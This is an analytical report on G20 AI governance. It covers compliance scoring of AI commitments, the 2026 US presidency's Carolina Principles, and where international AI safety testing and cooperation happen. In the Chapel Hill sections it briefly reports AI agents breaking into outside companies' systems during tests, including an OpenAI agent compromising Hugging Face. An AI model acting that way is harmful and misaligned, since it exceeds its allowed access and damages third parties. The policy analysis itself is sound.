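The G20 Research Group, which Rapson and Kirton (2024) describe as a global network of scholars, students and professionals, has been checking leaders' promises since 2009. Its analysts first search the declaration for commitments, meaning specific public promises of future action that the members have agreed on. According to Raina and Batra, they found 290 in the New Delhi declaration and chose nine to assess. The analysts aim to choose commitments that reflect the G20's agenda and the host's priorities, that they can measure, and that a government could make some progress on within a year. The last two criteria probably favour promises to hold talks over promises to make something safer.

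For each chosen promise, the group defines what a government must do to comply, then collects evidence of each member's actions from public information, official documents and the media. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or unfinished work, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what it promised. The group publishes an interim score some months after the summit and a final one shortly before the next. The final New Delhi score covers the period from September 2023 to either October or November 2024; the published versions disagree on the end date.

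The group also converts average scores to percentages by adding one and multiplying by 50. Russia's average of 0 on the New Delhi promises becomes 50%, and an average of +0.40 becomes 70%, which is easy to mistake for seven out of ten promises kept.

### Full marks for New Delhi

The AI commitment averaged +1.00, the highest score of the nine, compared with +0.69 across all nine. Every member complied fully, including South Africa and Russia, which ranked second to last and last overall. Russia complied fully with none of the other eight. The AI commitment was probably easy to meet, since even the two weakest performers fully complied.

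To pass, a government had to promote international cooperation on AI and further discussions on governing it. The promise's aims were to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits fairly and reduce its risks. Raina and Batra expected governments to direct their actions at those aims, but their rule did not test whether any risk had fallen or anyone had shared a benefit.

Argentina's case shows how little a member had to do to earn partial marks. Argentina and Mexico were the only two members with just partial marks at the interim stage, when the average was +0.90. *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) lists three Argentine actions. In September 2023 Argentina co-organised a seminar on web accessibility and AI, and in October it held a regional conference on AI and "digital sovereignty". In March 2024 it agreed to a United Nations resolution on safe,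 secure and trustworthy AI. The analysts counted its agreement to the resolution as "strong action" on cooperation but found too little action on governance. The governance finding was a judgement call, because the October conference had discussed regional rules for AI.

By the final report Argentina had full marks, on the strength of six more actions:

- It joined a group of countries that support voluntary principles and a code of conduct for AI.
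- It took part in adopting the text of a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights.
- Its lower house of parliament co-hosted a regional meeting of legislators on AI.
- It agreed to a second UN resolution, on helping developing countries build AI skills.
- Its labour minister and its digital minister each joined a G20 declaration that mentioned AI.

The last item is circular, since the analysts counted two G20 texts as evidence that a G20 promise had been kept. They also credit Argentina with "signing" the convention, but the only event they record is the adoption of the text, which comes before signature. Two of the actions happened within the period given on the interim report's title page, so part of the improvement may come from better record-keeping. The seminar and the conference both took place under the previous government, before Javier Milei became president in December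 2023. Few of the listed actions appear to have resulted from the New Delhi summit.

The bigger problem is that the Research Group doesn't apply the rule it used for Argentina to similar countries outside the G20, or to G20 members in the year before the summit. The General Assembly adopted both UN resolutions by consensus, so every UN member could claim them. Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay, which are not in the G20, also took part in adopting the convention. Scored on the same evidence, Costa Rica would probably do about as well as Argentina without having made the promise. Either comparison would be a better test of whether the promise made a difference.

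The evidence that Australia and Brazil kept their G20 commitment includes the fact that they signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Both governments therefore got credit for keeping a G20 promise by making an agreement outside the G20, about a danger that the G20 declarations do not name.

### Rio and Johannesburg

The Research Group assessed 13 of the 174 commitments made at Rio, and none of the 13 was about AI (Wu and Kaur 2025, *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*). It had counted eight commitments on digital subjects (Warren 2024, *The 2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Commitments*) but assessed only the promise to work with online platforms on transparency and responsibility. It did not score the leaders' promise of an approach to regulation that "will limit risks" from AI, which is a pity because a government could plausibly have failed to keep it.

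The test for the platform promise was much stricter than the one for AI the year before. For full marks, a government had to meet representatives of a platform and another interested party, and there had to be evidence of what the government contributed. Just attending a meeting earned partial marks at most. The average score was +0.57. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa got full marks. Seven members, including the United States and Argentina, got partial marks, and Mexico failed.

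| Leaders' promise | Full marks | Partial | Failed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bali, 2022: enable data free flow with trust | 13 | 7 | 0 | +0.65 |
| New Delhi, 2023: cooperate on AI and discuss its governance | 20 | 0 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Rio, 2024: work with platforms on transparency | 13 | 7 | 1 | +0.57 |

Even the stricter test measures meetings, so China's full marks on it do not show that Chinese platforms are now open about what they delete. Much of the evidence Wu and Kaur give for Argentina concerns personal data protection and public access to government information, which are only loosely related to platforms.

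The average score across all the Rio promises fell to +0.40. The United States dropped from +0.89 to −0.46, the lowest score of any member, but its drop explains only about a fifth of the fall in the average. Comparisons between years are rough because the analysts choose different promises each time.

In late August 2026, the G20 Research Group's list of publications, *G20 Analysis*, had no compliance report on Johannesburg. The final reports on New Delhi and Rio each came out a few days before the next summit, so one on Johannesburg may appear just before leaders meet in Miami. John Kirton, the group's director, did not expect much from the Johannesburg commitments. He counted 195 in the declaration, more than the average summit produces, but thought most promised to carry on as before and very few required anyone to monitor the results.

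The law professor Danny Bradlow, whom Ramburuth and colleagues quote, went further and called the same text "almost totally devoid of commitments for which states can be held accountable". His assessment is compatible with Kirton's count, which included every promise of future action, whether or not anyone could hold a government to it.

### What could be counted

Under the Research Group's definition of a commitment, the vague promise to hold discussions on AI counts, but most of the practical projects do not, because leaders never promised to do anything in particular for them. Leaders only welcomed AI for Africa and noted UNESCO's Technology Policy Assistance Facility. Ministers only recorded that Brazil had presented its AI readiness toolkit, so a member that does not use the toolkit breaks no commitment.

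AI for Africa has modest targets. It is meant to train 15,000 civil servants, or about 270 per country if they were spread evenly over the African Union's 55 member states. Its target of 30 education officials in 15 countries comes to two per country. Two well-placed officials can matter a good deal, but they could also change jobs within a year.

These targets also measure how many people are reached, not what they can do afterwards. A judge who sat through a two-hour online talk would count the same as one who learned to question a biased risk score in court. *G20 Commitments to Africa* (2025), a handbook from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), recommends measuring developmental outcomes effectively. For the court staff, that might mean checking a year later whether any had used the training in a case.

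Money and computing power are harder to assess because the initiative has no target for either and relies on voluntary and in-kind contributions, which are easy to overstate. Suppose a cloud company gives African universities credits worth $10 million at list prices, which expire after twelve months, but the universities have only enough engineers to use a tenth of them. The initiative could report $10 million when researchers had received $1 million of computing. It would be more useful to report how many hours of computing African users ran and who decided which projects got them.

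The results of UNESCO's facility could be measured by counting, for example, the governments that asked for help, the policies they drafted with it, or the policies they then adopted and funded. The number of governments asking for help is likely to be the largest figure and the one an organisation is most tempted to publish. A country might also have written the same policy without help. Use of Brazil's toolkit would be easier to check, since a government that had used it could publish its assessment.

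The Johannesburg and Maceió texts date from the launch of the projects, so they cannot show whether the commitments were carried out. The G20's Development Working Group has produced comprehensive accountability reports every three years since 2016, and in 2017 it began to look at commitments from all parts of the G20, according to T20 Brasil, the think tanks' group of Brazil's presidency. A similar report on AI for Africa would be welcome, although the governments that took on the work would be assessing themselves.

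### Did the wording change national law or strategy?

A law passed after a G20 text may already have been in progress. Indonesia's parliament passed the country's first general data protection law in September 2022, less than three weeks after the digital ministers met in Bali, but the government had sent it the bill in January 2020, almost two years before Indonesia took the chair. The presidency did not prompt the bill, though it may have given politicians a reason to finish it, since lacking a data law would embarrass a host that talks about trust in data.

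Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill soon after the Rio summit, but its sponsor had introduced it in May 2023, seven months before Brazil's G20 presidency began. Brazil's domestic campaign to regulate platforms and AI more likely influenced the G20 text than the reverse.

In March 2024, six months after G20 leaders endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach, India did nearly the opposite by issuing a short-lived advisory that told companies to get permission before deploying certain AI models. The G20 wording presumably carried little weight with the Indian government, or someone would have raised it before the advisory went out.

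South Africa has changed its position since its presidency. In September 2026, President Ramaphosa endorsed the testing of frontier models, which the Johannesburg paragraphs on AI do not ask for. The security incidents of that year are a much more likely cause of the change than the G20 text.

Dates can rule out G20 influence more easily than they can establish it. A citation would be better evidence, such as an explanatory note in which a ministry gives the G20 text as its reason for a clause. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence, because a ministry could have taken "transparency", "accountability" and "human-centred" from the OECD's recommendation, which used them before the G20 adopted them. Only two members mentioned any G20 influence in the 2025 survey.

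The texts leave governments to decide what to do about AI. According to the chair's statement of South Africa's AI task force, the G20 meeting "affirmed that jurisdictions are entitled to develop, adopt and regulate AI", subject to international law and applicable legal frameworks. A government could act consistently with this without changing anything at home.

The clearest trace of G20 wording is in another diplomatic text, the Bletchley declaration, with its copy of New Delhi's list of issues.

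## What happened to this agenda when the United States took the chair in 2026?

Most of the agenda disappeared from the G20's agreed language on AI after the United States took the chair, and the other members present accepted this. South Africa could not object because the United States had not invited it. In September 2026, ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed that governments should rely mainly on existing rules for new technologies. They kept references to the 2019 AI principles, capacity building and data free flow with trust, but did not mention disinformation or the AI divide.

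### A narrower agenda and an uninvited member

When the United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025, its government promised to return the group to its "core mission of driving economic growth and prosperity", according to the US Department of State's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025). The presidency's three themes were lighter regulation, affordable energy and new technologies. Brookings, a Washington think tank, lists a working group for each theme and another on trade. Inequality and development, the organising ideas of the Brazilian and South African presidencies, were not among the themes.

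The sherpas' work on the leaders' declaration seems to have followed the same pattern. After the sherpas met in Washington at the end of June, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported that the United States had pressed to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender. It wanted to focus on immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". The report relies on two unnamed delegates, one of them openly critical of the Americans, so it may not be balanced.

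President Trump announced in a November 2025 post, kept in the G20 archive at the University of Toronto, that South Africa would not be invited to the G20 in 2026. His stated reason was that South Africa had refused to hand over the presidency to a representative of the American embassy. South Africa's G20 Presidency replied in *President Cyril Ramaphosa Notes US statement on South Africa’s G20 Participation* (2025) that South Africa had handed over the presidency at its foreign ministry to an embassy official, because the United States had not come to the summit.

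In December, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave further reasons for excluding South Africa. He accused it of "spite, division, and radical agendas" and of having "routinely ignored" American objections to joint texts, as quoted in IANS's *China backs South Africa after US leaves it out of G20 ministerial* (2026). The second complaint has some basis, since South Africa published a leaders' declaration that the United States had told it not to issue. South Africa answered that it was a member "in its own name and right". However, its presidential spokesman said it would sit out the 2026 meetings and return when Britain took the chair, eNCA (2025) reported.

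Other members objected late and mildly to South Africa's exclusion. In June, its envoy in New Delhi, Anil Sooklal, said that no country could change the group's membership alone and that several members disagreed with the decision, according to ANI's *South Africa Envoy Criticizes US Over G20 Exclusion* (2026). But Channel Africa's *Minister criticises G20 silence over SA’s exclusion from US meetings* reports that in September the foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, was disappointed that other members were not speaking out. He also ruled out asking anyone to boycott the meetings.

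Russia objected to South Africa's exclusion, according to Channel Africa's *Russia objects to SA's exclusion from G20*, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for the country to be invited. China publicly backed South Africa on 30 October, when the G20 foreign ministers met in Atlanta without it. By then South Africa's ambassador in Washington, Roelf Meyer, was saying that the country had moved on and was already talking to the British about 2027, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026).

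SAIIA's *The US G20 Presidency* warns that excluding South Africa sets a precedent and casts doubt on the troika as a means of continuity. The exclusion damaged the AI agenda fairly directly. As the previous chair, South Africa had the most reason to defend the AI for Africa Initiative, which leaders had welcomed in Johannesburg, but it was absent from the talks on the G20's next AI text. Neither text agreed at Chapel Hill mentions the initiative.

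### Did "all 20 countries" agree?

The United States Commerce Department and the White House science office hosted the G20's Innovation Ministerial in Chapel Hill on 1 and 2 September 2026. Ministers issued a joint statement and a separate set of Carolina Principles. At the end, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "we had all 20 countries agree", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

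The G20 has 21 members: 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Lutnick's figure of 20 is therefore right only if it leaves out South Africa and counts the two unions as countries, though Lutnick may simply have been using the group's name. The evidence that South Africa was absent is indirect but strong. Its government had said it would sit out the whole year, and three weeks after Chapel Hill, Lamola was complaining that South Africa was excluded from the American meetings in general. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) gives no number.

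Both Chapel Hill texts open in the name of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". South Africa had used similar wording in the Johannesburg declaration, which was issued by the leaders "who gathered" there without the United States. The Johannesburg declaration therefore lacks the endorsement of the United States and Argentina. The Chapel Hill texts lack South Africa's, so a later chair could not quote them to South Africa as something it had accepted.

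### Old rules first, new rules for gaps

The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) never mentions AI, although the press treated it as an agreement about AI. It contains 24 principles for any new technology, all introduced by the words "We aim to". Most concern research funding, places to test products, government purchasing and training. The principles important for regulation are in the last part, on adoption.

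Governments should apply "existing sector-specific regulatory frameworks" where appropriate. A medical regulator would judge software that reads X-rays, and a banking supervisor would judge software that approves loans. Both already know their fields and can enforce their decisions. Any new regulation should deal with "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address, without duplicating protections. The White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave commercial drones as an example, because aviation rules did not foresee large-scale drone deliveries.

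This approach suits the harms that concerned the four earlier presidencies better than it suits catastrophic ones. Many countries already have laws against biased lending or the misuse of personal data. But the sector rules are meant to govern the *use* of a technology, and a frontier model in training or testing does not yet belong to any sector. The AI models that broke into outside companies' systems in the summer of 2026 did so during tests. The principles would plausibly allow a law on how laboratories must isolate such tests, since it could count as filling a gap. They do not specify who decides whether a gap exists, so in practice each government will decide for itself.

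Under another principle, governments should consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption, among other factors". Opportunity cost means the benefit people lose while they wait. Suppose a health regulator takes six months to check a tool that would find 500 extra cases of tuberculosis a month. The delay means 3,000 missed or late diagnoses, which the regulator should weigh against the patients a faulty tool would wrongly send home.

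That point is fair, and it is close to the best defence of India's position in 2023, that missing out on a useful service is itself a harm. However, the principles have no matching clause on the harm of adopting something too early. The calculation is also much harder for rare disasters, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely they are and a government cannot undo a pandemic the way it can end a delay.

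### Did members agree to create no new regulators?

*US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, describes the Carolina Principles as asking members to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. Neither Chapel Hill text contains such a sentence. The nearest wording is the advice to rely on existing frameworks "where possible", but that advice concerns rules, which existing or new institutions could enforce. A government could follow all 24 principles and still set up an AI agency to enforce a law that fills a gap in existing rules.

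The report probably confused what the United States wanted with what it got. Before the meeting, a White House official said the Americans would press members not to create new organisations to oversee AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, told the ministers that an "FDA for AI", an agency that approves models before release as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, would be a disaster. If the Americans proposed a sentence against new regulators, the other members kept it out, though only the drafts could confirm that.

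Sacks argued that approval of a medicine can take years while companies release new AI models every two months, and that laws on fraud, discrimination, privacy and defective products already cover AI. IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (2026) reports that Sacks was open to more disclosure and audits. His argument about speed is persuasive against a review that lasts years but weak against a few weeks of testing. Most of the laws he listed also punish or compensate after the harm is done, which is of little use if the harm is very large.

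The American government had not settled the question at home either. It had finished a framework for reviewing some frontier models before deployment but had not published it, according to Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*. Officials were also debating an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision, while the United States was asking other governments not to create new AI regulators.

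### What survived and what vanished

The G20 (2026) addressed AI directly in its Innovation Ministerial Statement, in six sections on subjects from public services to supply chains. The table compares the Chapel Hill texts with the earlier ones.

| Subject | Earlier G20 texts | Chapel Hill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles | Leaders "reaffirm" them (2023, 2025) | Ministers "acknowledge" them |
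| Data free flow with trust | Important for public infrastructure, data sharing and AI | A way to share information about supply chains |
| Capacity building | Help for developing countries with AI | Voluntary; developing countries named only for help with intellectual property |
| Regulation of AI | "Pro-innovation", and "will limit risks" (2024) | Existing sector rules; new rules for gaps |
| International governance | "Further discussions on international governance" (2023) | "Allowing for engagement in international discussions" |
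| AI and work | "Risks for their rights and well-being" (2024) | New skills; AI as "a powerful tool for augmentation" |
| Information integrity | Defined by ministers (2024) | Nothing |
| AI divide | Named with concern by ministers (2024) | Nothing |
| Catastrophic risk | Nothing | Nothing |

The remaining items are weaker than they look. A government that "acknowledges" principles accepts that they exist but doesn't promise to stand by them, as it would if it "reaffirmed" them. Developing countries are mentioned once, in a passage about helping them "develop and administer" intellectual property frameworks. Inequality is addressed only indirectly, through a promise in the section on training workers that the benefits of innovation will be "widely shared".

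Some topics gained space. Rio's brief call for global discussion of AI and copyright became a whole section, in which ministers mention "prior and express consent" and fair remuneration for rights holders but leave the disputes to each member's courts and legislature.

The Chapel Hill ministers also dropped specific terms. The leaders in Rio wanted "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but the ministers repeatedly wrote "secure and trustworthy". They wanted to protect people "from risks" but named none. They omitted bias and human oversight, which were both in the list of issues that leaders had repeated since New Delhi, and referred to "fundamental freedoms" instead of human rights.

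No G20 declaration had ever mentioned catastrophic AI risk, so the United States did not remove it. But the United States also omitted it, despite having the leading frontier AI developers and having signed the Bletchley declaration, so the priorities of the developing-country chairs cannot fully explain the earlier omissions. The G20's economic mandate seems to explain them even less well, since the Americans reportedly wanted terrorism in the leaders' declaration.

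The ministers must have known about the danger. According to Geo News, an OpenAI agent had recently compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that, in the week of the meeting, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The Chapel Hill ministers wrote instead that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Consumers can judge whether a chatbot is useful, but an AI agent may hack a company that was never its developer's customer.

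### Sovereignty and data localisation change sides

India spoke of a "sovereign right" to data in 2019 and South Africa of "sovereign" AI in 2025, and both gave governments a reason to intervene. At Chapel Hill, ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". This time the target was probably international rules, since the United States was campaigning against new oversight bodies.

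The European Union could also cite the clause to defend its AI law against US complaints, and Brazil could do the same for its platform rules. Ministers also want "domestic technological capabilities", which is close to South Africa's aim, but they offer no help paying for them.

A decision in June 2026 had shown why countries want such capabilities. The United States temporarily barred foreigners, including its European allies, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic, The Star reported. South Africa had warned about this kind of dependence.

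The change on data is clearer. India, Indonesia and South Africa had refused to join the Osaka Track partly to stay free to require local data storage. The Chapel Hill ministers included "unnecessary data localization mandates", along with compulsory technology transfer, in a list of market barriers to "identify and address". This is the position Trump took at Osaka. India could still accept it, because a government that requires local storage can say its own rule is necessary, and the same sentence includes respect for "applicable legal frameworks". But American trade negotiators can now quote an agreed G20 phrase against such rules.

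### Why the others agreed

China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, argued for open-source AI as a way to close the digital divide and for the United Nations as the main channel for AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). The joint statement includes neither point. Jiang also wanted an "open, fair and non-discriminatory" global standards system, but the statement uses those words to describe market competition. China may have had other reasons to be agreeable, since President Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump in Washington within weeks.

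The European Union already had an AI law in force, so it needed wording that did not condemn that law. The statement supports "risk-based approaches", which the European law uses, and its reference to "applicable legal frameworks" covers the rest of the law. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, told Bloomberg after the meeting that governments should prepare together for new threats such as attacks by rogue AI models, and that agreement among so many countries was "not easy". The EU evidently wanted more on safety than it got. It was also under pressure from American tariffs over its digital rules.

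Canada's delegation planned to ask for a balance between innovation and "public trust and safety". The Carolina Principles mention public trust as a means to "broad, beneficial adoption" but do not mention public safety.

Much less is known about India and Brazil. India was among the countries due to send ministers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Washington to press G20 on light-touch AI regulation*, and the head of Brazil's delegation held talks with Jiang. India had little reason to resist, because the "pro-innovation" regulation it got the G20 to endorse in 2023 is similar in spirit to the Carolina Principles. Brazil gave up more, because it had put disinformation and the AI divide into the G20's language two years earlier. It may not have wanted another quarrel over online speech after new American tariffs on its goods took effect in July. The copyright passage, at least, suits Brazil's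 unfinished AI bill, which would make developers pay rights holders.

The most general reason is that agreeing committed members to very little. The phrase "where appropriate" occurs four times in the principles, and no member has to change a law. Some wording, such as the reference to "different levels of development", was probably a concession to poorer members. Lutnick credited the delegations with not staying out of the consensus "to make a point". In Cape Town a year earlier, the United States had stayed out of a text that every other delegation present accepted.

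### Miami, as of early December

The leaders meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, the president's golf resort near Miami. South Asian Herald reported in April that Poland is the only full guest country. The invitation list still left out South Africa at the end of October, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). *Саммит G20 во Флориде 14-15 декабря 2026. Обновляется* (Волков, 2026) reports that foreign minister Sergei Lavrov will lead Russia's delegation.

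The American hosts plan to present the Carolina Principles to the leaders for formal adoption, but the leaders could instead mention them briefly or leave them out. Xi has a different emphasis. His essay in Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of leaders' essays, is titled "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance".

Trump's remarks on AI risk shifted during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). On 4 October he announced a task force on AI, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (October 2026). A month later he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be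 managed...* (November 2026).

On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). His officials had negotiated a softer line at Chapel Hill, where members kept the right to write new rules wherever existing law falls short.

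## What does this mean for international cooperation on AI safety?

Governments do most of their work on severe AI risks outside the G20. None of the four countries that chaired the G20 from 2022 to 2025 belongs to the most technical part of that work, a network of institutes that test AI models. They do belong to the United Nations and BRICS, where they have more of a say, but neither body can examine a model. The G20 agenda probably did little to cause this split. Britain hopes to unite the members in 2027 around human control of AI, but its plan so far offers developing countries little of what the four asked for as chairs.

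### Where governments work on severe risks

The testing network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later its members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India announced a safety institute in January 2025 but is not a member.

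The network's members try to agree on how to measure models, but the network cannot approve or ban them. Two institutes testing whether the same model can break into a computer system may report opposite results if one gives it a single attempt and the other gives it fifty attempts and better tools. Members finished their first guidance on such problems in July 2026. The guidance covers the choice of tests, comparable settings and scoring, and ways to get a model to perform at its best. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

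This guidance concerns method, so it suits either account of risk. Some papers by individual members fit one account better, and some fit the other. Canada's institute discusses withholding details of biological and cyber tests when those details could help an attacker. Singapore's institute explains how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions instead of the model alone, which is close to what Liz Orembo wanted for harms that arise in use.

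The UN General Assembly created two new bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year but do not prescribe policy. It is the closest body yet to the IPCC-style panel that von der Leyen proposed in New Delhi. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss the subject. Both bodies cover a broad range of risks but exclude military AI.

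BRICS is the only smaller group that includes all four countries, since Indonesia joined in January 2025. That July, its leaders issued a statement on AI that put the UN at the centre of AI governance, defended each state's right to regulate and develop AI, and asked for wider access to the technology. The statement mostly follows the development account. BRICS has no testing institute, but it gives the four countries regular meetings with China, which has some of the world's strongest AI developers.

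In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, which would coordinate policy and help developing countries build up their AI. Yicai reported that President Xi Jinping made a similar case at the 2026 World AI Conference, calling for countries to align their development strategies, rules and technical standards.

The Paris Call of November 2026 deals most directly with severe harm. In the text, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They single out cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. Developers also promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc,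 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks enforcement. That seems right, because the signatories created no body to check whether they keep their promises.

| Body or text | What it can do | Account of risk | The four countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing network | Agree on how to test models | Method, which suits both | None is a member |
| UN scientific panel | Assess research every year | Broad, but not military | All vote on its membership in the General Assembly |
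| UN Global Dialogue | Bring all governments together | Broad, but not military | All can attend |
| BRICS | Agree on joint positions | Mainly development | All are members |
| China's proposed organisation | Coordinate rules and help poorer countries | Mainly development | Open to them |
| Paris Call | Promise shared evaluations and incident reports | Mainly catastrophic | None on the list of 10 November |

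### Does the G20 agenda push AI safety towards the United Nations?

The G20 agenda could move safety cooperation to the UN, where every state has a say and agreement takes longer. The texts contain some evidence of this. The Johannesburg leaders recognised that the UN has a role, BRICS gave it the central role, and China asked at Chapel Hill for the UN to be the main channel for AI standards. If these governments accepted rules on frontier AI only from the UN, a small group could not act quickly on behalf of everyone.

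The four countries seem to like the UN for its votes but to join smaller groups when these are useful. South Africa's President Ramaphosa signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI, which Finland's president organised outside the UN. In November, India joined the United States, Britain, Japan and others in a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer and misuse (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). India, Indonesia and Brazil had also accepted the Bletchley text.

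A move to the UN would not necessarily be bad for safety. The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, and the Paris signatories listed that meeting among the work they were building on. The International Atomic Energy Agency shows that a body in the UN system can inspect dangerous technology once states agree.

The greater danger is that the UN bodies will exist but have little influence. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' think tank LSE IDEAS, call this "hollowness" and name the scientific panel among the mechanisms at risk. They also warn of fragmentation, in which competing regimes led by the G7 and China split technical standards. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the risk of fragmentation is growing. The four former chairs could help reduce it because they talk to both sides, but they would need technical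 staff to do more than pass on messages.

### Is capacity building becoming the price of taking part?

Developing countries might also refuse to cooperate on safety until they receive computing power, training or money. Their governments link these subjects, as India's did in its foreword to the 2026 safety report.

Countries can link AI safety and capacity without making one a condition of the other. All four countries have backed either the Bletchley declaration or the September call, although neither promised them computing power. The clearest G20 results on capacity, such as AI for Africa, rely on voluntary contributions, and nobody has made them a condition for reporting accidents or accepting tests.

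Demands for help could grow stronger if rich countries asked others to do more than sign an agreement. A treaty might require every member to inspect data centres, secure stolen or leaked models and report incidents within days. A government with only three AI specialists could reasonably answer that it cannot do this without help. The help would then be needed to make the treaty work, rather than being a reward for joining it.

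Some cooperation on AI safety would be cheap. France's institute, writing for the testing network, advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking which decision a test will inform, then use light tests to see whether to look closer. Following that advice, a small team in Jakarta could check whether a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous instructions in Javanese, and leave the expensive biology tests to London. Another cheap option is the Trusted AI Commons from India's summit, which India's Ministry of External Affairs describes as voluntary and non-binding. But tools are of little use to a government with no one to run them, so funding staff matters more than sharing tools.

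### Will a few rich states do all the testing?

The testing network's membership is the best evidence that testing may become the work of a few rich states, since Kenya is its only low- or middle-income member. Most governments behind the Paris Call are rich too, although Sierra Leone signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments on the first day and left the text open to others. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had joined by the next day.

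The G20 agenda does little to explain why the four countries are not in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network grew out of the Seoul summit of May 2024, whose leaders' declaration none of the four signed, and it was already meeting before South Africa took the G20 chair. Its founders mostly chose governments that had an institute or planned one. At most, the four presidencies can be faulted for giving their digital officials other work.

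A small group of testers also has advantages. Few countries have frontier AI developers, and if fifty governments ran the same test, they would waste scarce experts' time and make leaks more likely. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, with a shared public repository. A regulator in Brasília could then read the results without repeating the tests.

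But the regulator could not choose the questions, and other members of the network might not choose them with Brazil in mind. In February 2026 the American standards agency, NIST (2026), wrote that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for good measurement. This is normal for a government agency, but it gives Brazil or South Africa a reason to want a seat. The network would also gain testers who speak languages in which safeguards often fail.

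### How a severe risk can reach the G20 through finance

The G20 can deal with severe AI risk even if its leaders' declarations don't mention catastrophe. In September 2026, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, one of the G20's technical bodies, warned finance ministers about AI-driven cyber risk, which is part of the subject. G20 leaders created the Board in London in 2009, after the banking crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa.

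The Board cannot make law. It identifies a weakness and publishes recommendations or a standard, often with other bodies that specialise in banking or securities. G20 ministers or leaders endorse the result. Each country's regulators then write it into their own rules, and the Board publishes reviews of which countries have done so.

The rules for failing banks show what this can achieve. In 2015 the Board set a minimum amount of debt and capital that the world's largest banks must hold so that investors, not taxpayers, bear the losses when a bank fails. G20 leaders endorsed the standard in Antalya that November. The US Federal Reserve adopted a rule to implement it a year later, and the European Union passed legislation in 2019. Banks from emerging economies, in practice Chinese banks, had until 2025 to reach the first required level, six years longer than the others.

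The Board might recommend that banks test their defences against AI agents and report AI-assisted attacks quickly in a common format. It already published a format for reporting cyber incidents in 2025. The central banks of Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa could then add the recommendation to their own rules and give smaller banks a later deadline. Banks might also have to get prompt warnings from their AI suppliers, which would put some pressure on AI laboratories.

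This method suits a divided G20 because the officials involved have legal powers at home and can agree that a bank needs protection without agreeing about the risk of human extinction. It also fits the American preference for existing sector rules, since the Board is long established and acts through existing regulators.

The Board, however, covers only harm that passes through the financial system, and bank regulators cannot order a laboratory to isolate a test properly.

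Other G20 work could address other AI risks. The Pandemic Fund, which Indonesia launched in Bali in 2022, pays for disease surveillance and laboratories in poorer countries. Better surveillance would help against a pathogen designed with AI as well as a natural one, whether or not the fund's documents mention AI.

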